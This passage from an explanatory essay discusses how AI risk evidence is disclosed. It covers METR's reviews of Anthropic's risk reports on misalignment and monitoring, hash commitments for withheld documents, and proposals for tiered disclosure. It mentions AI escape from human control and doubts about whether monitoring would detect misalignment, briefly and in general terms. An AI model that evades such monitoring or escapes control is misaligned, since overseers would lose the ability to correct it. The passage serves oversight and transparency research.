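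METR, the evaluation group, read the internal version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also guessed that the risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, not Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Reading the omitted examples also lowered their opinion of the company's monitoring.

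Someone who read only the public report would have got the same rating but a worse idea of how long it would last. Risk that is low because of good safeguards may stay low when the next model arrives, but risk that is low only because the models aren't capable enough to do much harm rises with each improvement.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal report, so they could judge whether the company's evidence supported its conclusion but not whether the evidence was complete. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but did neither. METR made small changes after Anthropic's comments without altering any conclusions. Outsiders can't check METR's reading of the missing examples because the examples remain secret.

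METR has since had much more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started to give a METR team "employee-like access", because some safety information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Two reports followed on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

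That threshold concerned how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was consistent with the company's best estimate but didn't show readers how close that estimate was to two.

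The second document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic did so because the information could help other AI developers move faster, so the redactions protected the company from competitors at least as much as they protected anyone from attackers. METR had kept the right to reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can see how much they are taking on trust.

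Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to relying on such trust. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so auditors have no agreed standard to apply, and the field can't develop one if experts base their judgements on evidence that others can't see. This objection is strong for the risks she discusses but much weaker for the waterworks' fail-safe test, where the pumps either stay within their limits or don't, and a trusted inspector's report that they did is strong evidence.

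METR also needs the companies' consent for anything it inspects. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and any of them could have left without the public being told. By contrast, a European supervisor inspecting a police system will have a legal right to the documents, although METR probably understands the technology better than most supervisors will.

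### Committing to a document before showing it

An organisation can also use a cryptographic hash to prove later that it has not changed a secret document. This is the same kind of short code that reveals altered data in AI component lists. If the water utility wanted to keep its detector's test report private for now, it would take the following steps.

1. It finishes the report and adds a long random number at the end.
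2. It calculates the hash of the whole file with a standard public method, such as SHA-256, which always produces 64 characters.
3. It publishes the hash, with the date, somewhere that it can't quietly edit, such as a newspaper or the regulator's website.
4. When the danger has passed, it publishes the report, including the random number.
5. Anyone can calculate the hash of the published file. If the result matches the old code, the file is the same one.

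Changing even a comma in the report would produce a completely different SHA-256 hash, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second document with the same hash. The file also includes a long secret random number to stop attackers from working out the report's contents by guessing. Suppose attackers know the report's exact wording apart from its results for the five kinds of intrusion. With 20 attempts at each, every kind has 21 possible results, from 0 to 20, so there are 21⁵, or 4,084,101, possible reports. Without the random number, a laptop could hash all of them in seconds and find the one that matches. With it, attackers would also have to guess the number, which is impractical.

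If the utility wants to publish most of the report immediately, it can add a separate random number to each page, hash each page, and publish the hashes. If four of the report's 14 pages list the missed intrusions, the utility publishes the other ten, which readers can check against their hashes right away. The remaining four hashes commit the utility to the contents of the withheld pages.

A matching hash proves that the document existed when the hash was published and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't prove that the document is true, that the tests were any good, or that no worse report has been withheld. A dishonest utility could commit to two reports, one showing a pass and one a failure, and later reveal whichever suited it. Announcing the number of tests in advance and publishing one hash for each prevents this. A hash also can't force anyone to reveal anything, so the promise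 to reveal the document needs a date and someone who can enforce it.

Anthropic used this method in April 2026, when it described software flaws that its Claude Mythos model had found and the makers hadn't yet repaired. The company published hashes of documents about some of the flaws, and promised to replace each hash with the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the maker. For flaws reported by the day of the announcement, 7 April, the deadline was 20 August at the latest, so readers can now check whether the company kept its promise. The hashes alone were evidence only that Anthropic had written something about each flaw, whereas a repair by the maker is good evidence that the flaw was real.

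The same method would help European inspectors who have to delete their copies. If they kept the hash, they could tell three years later whether the police had altered the file.

### Proposals for disclosure ladders

Two 2026 papers try to turn such practices into a general rule. Both concern research on AI risks rather than registers or contracts, but much of what they propose would also work for a utility.

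*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes four levels of restriction for researchers. The lowest is to publish everything the law allows. The second is to remove the dangerous details before publishing and record why. The third is to show the sensitive material only to vetted outsiders. The fourth is to announce that the material exists and why they are withholding it, then release it once the risk falls. The fourth level governs when people can read the material and the others govern who can read it, so they could overlap. For example, the utility's missed intrusions should go to the regulator now and to the public later.

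The more useful part is the procedure for using the ladder. A committee, including an independent safety reviewer and normally an outside expert, has to sign a form with five parts:

- who could misuse the material, how, and at what scale
- how plausible and how serious the harm is
- whether redaction or controlled access would reduce it
- which level of the ladder applies
- a date or condition for reconsidering

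If any part is missing, the committee has a reason to refuse the restriction. A public log then lists the level, the kind of material, the review date and the names of the members who signed. Anyone can appeal to a second committee, and at least half of its members must be new to the case.

Navaie tested a scoring guide for research papers, but not this procedure, so nobody knows how slow it would be or whether committees would ever refuse. The principal investigator sits on the committee and may have an interest in hiding a bad result. In companies, the internal safety team can replace the outside expert when the knowledge is proprietary, but for serious safety claims the committee still needs a named external reviewer. Publishing members' names makes them accountable, but at a waterworks it would also tell attackers whose computers hold the sensitive files. A regulator could keep the names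 on file and publish only the members' roles.

The form also has no place to record what the public loses when information is withheld. A committee that has to describe only the harm from publishing will tend to restrict too much. A sixth part could state who needs the information and what they would do with it.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts in AI, security and risk. The participants supported sharing the general findings of risk models widely and keeping detailed attack scenarios and figures for trusted technical bodies. Some wanted the amount of detail readers receive to depend on their security clearance or legal mandate. Participants also thought that a model's structure (which steps lead to harm) is often more useful to others than the exact numbers, which are more sensitive and less likely to apply elsewhere.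 The workshop is evidence that specialists find tiered disclosure sensible, but not that it has worked anywhere.

Participants also noted that, even with tiered access, an organisation that discloses a risk before it has a remedy may face lawsuits and bad publicity, which gives it a reason to keep quiet. They suggested legal protection for those who report early, and cited the American scheme in which pilots and other aviation staff report safety problems to NASA instead of their regulator. They also said auditors should not sell services to the developers they audit. A water utility has the same reason to keep quiet, and its inspector should be equally independent of the company that sold it the AI for its pumps.
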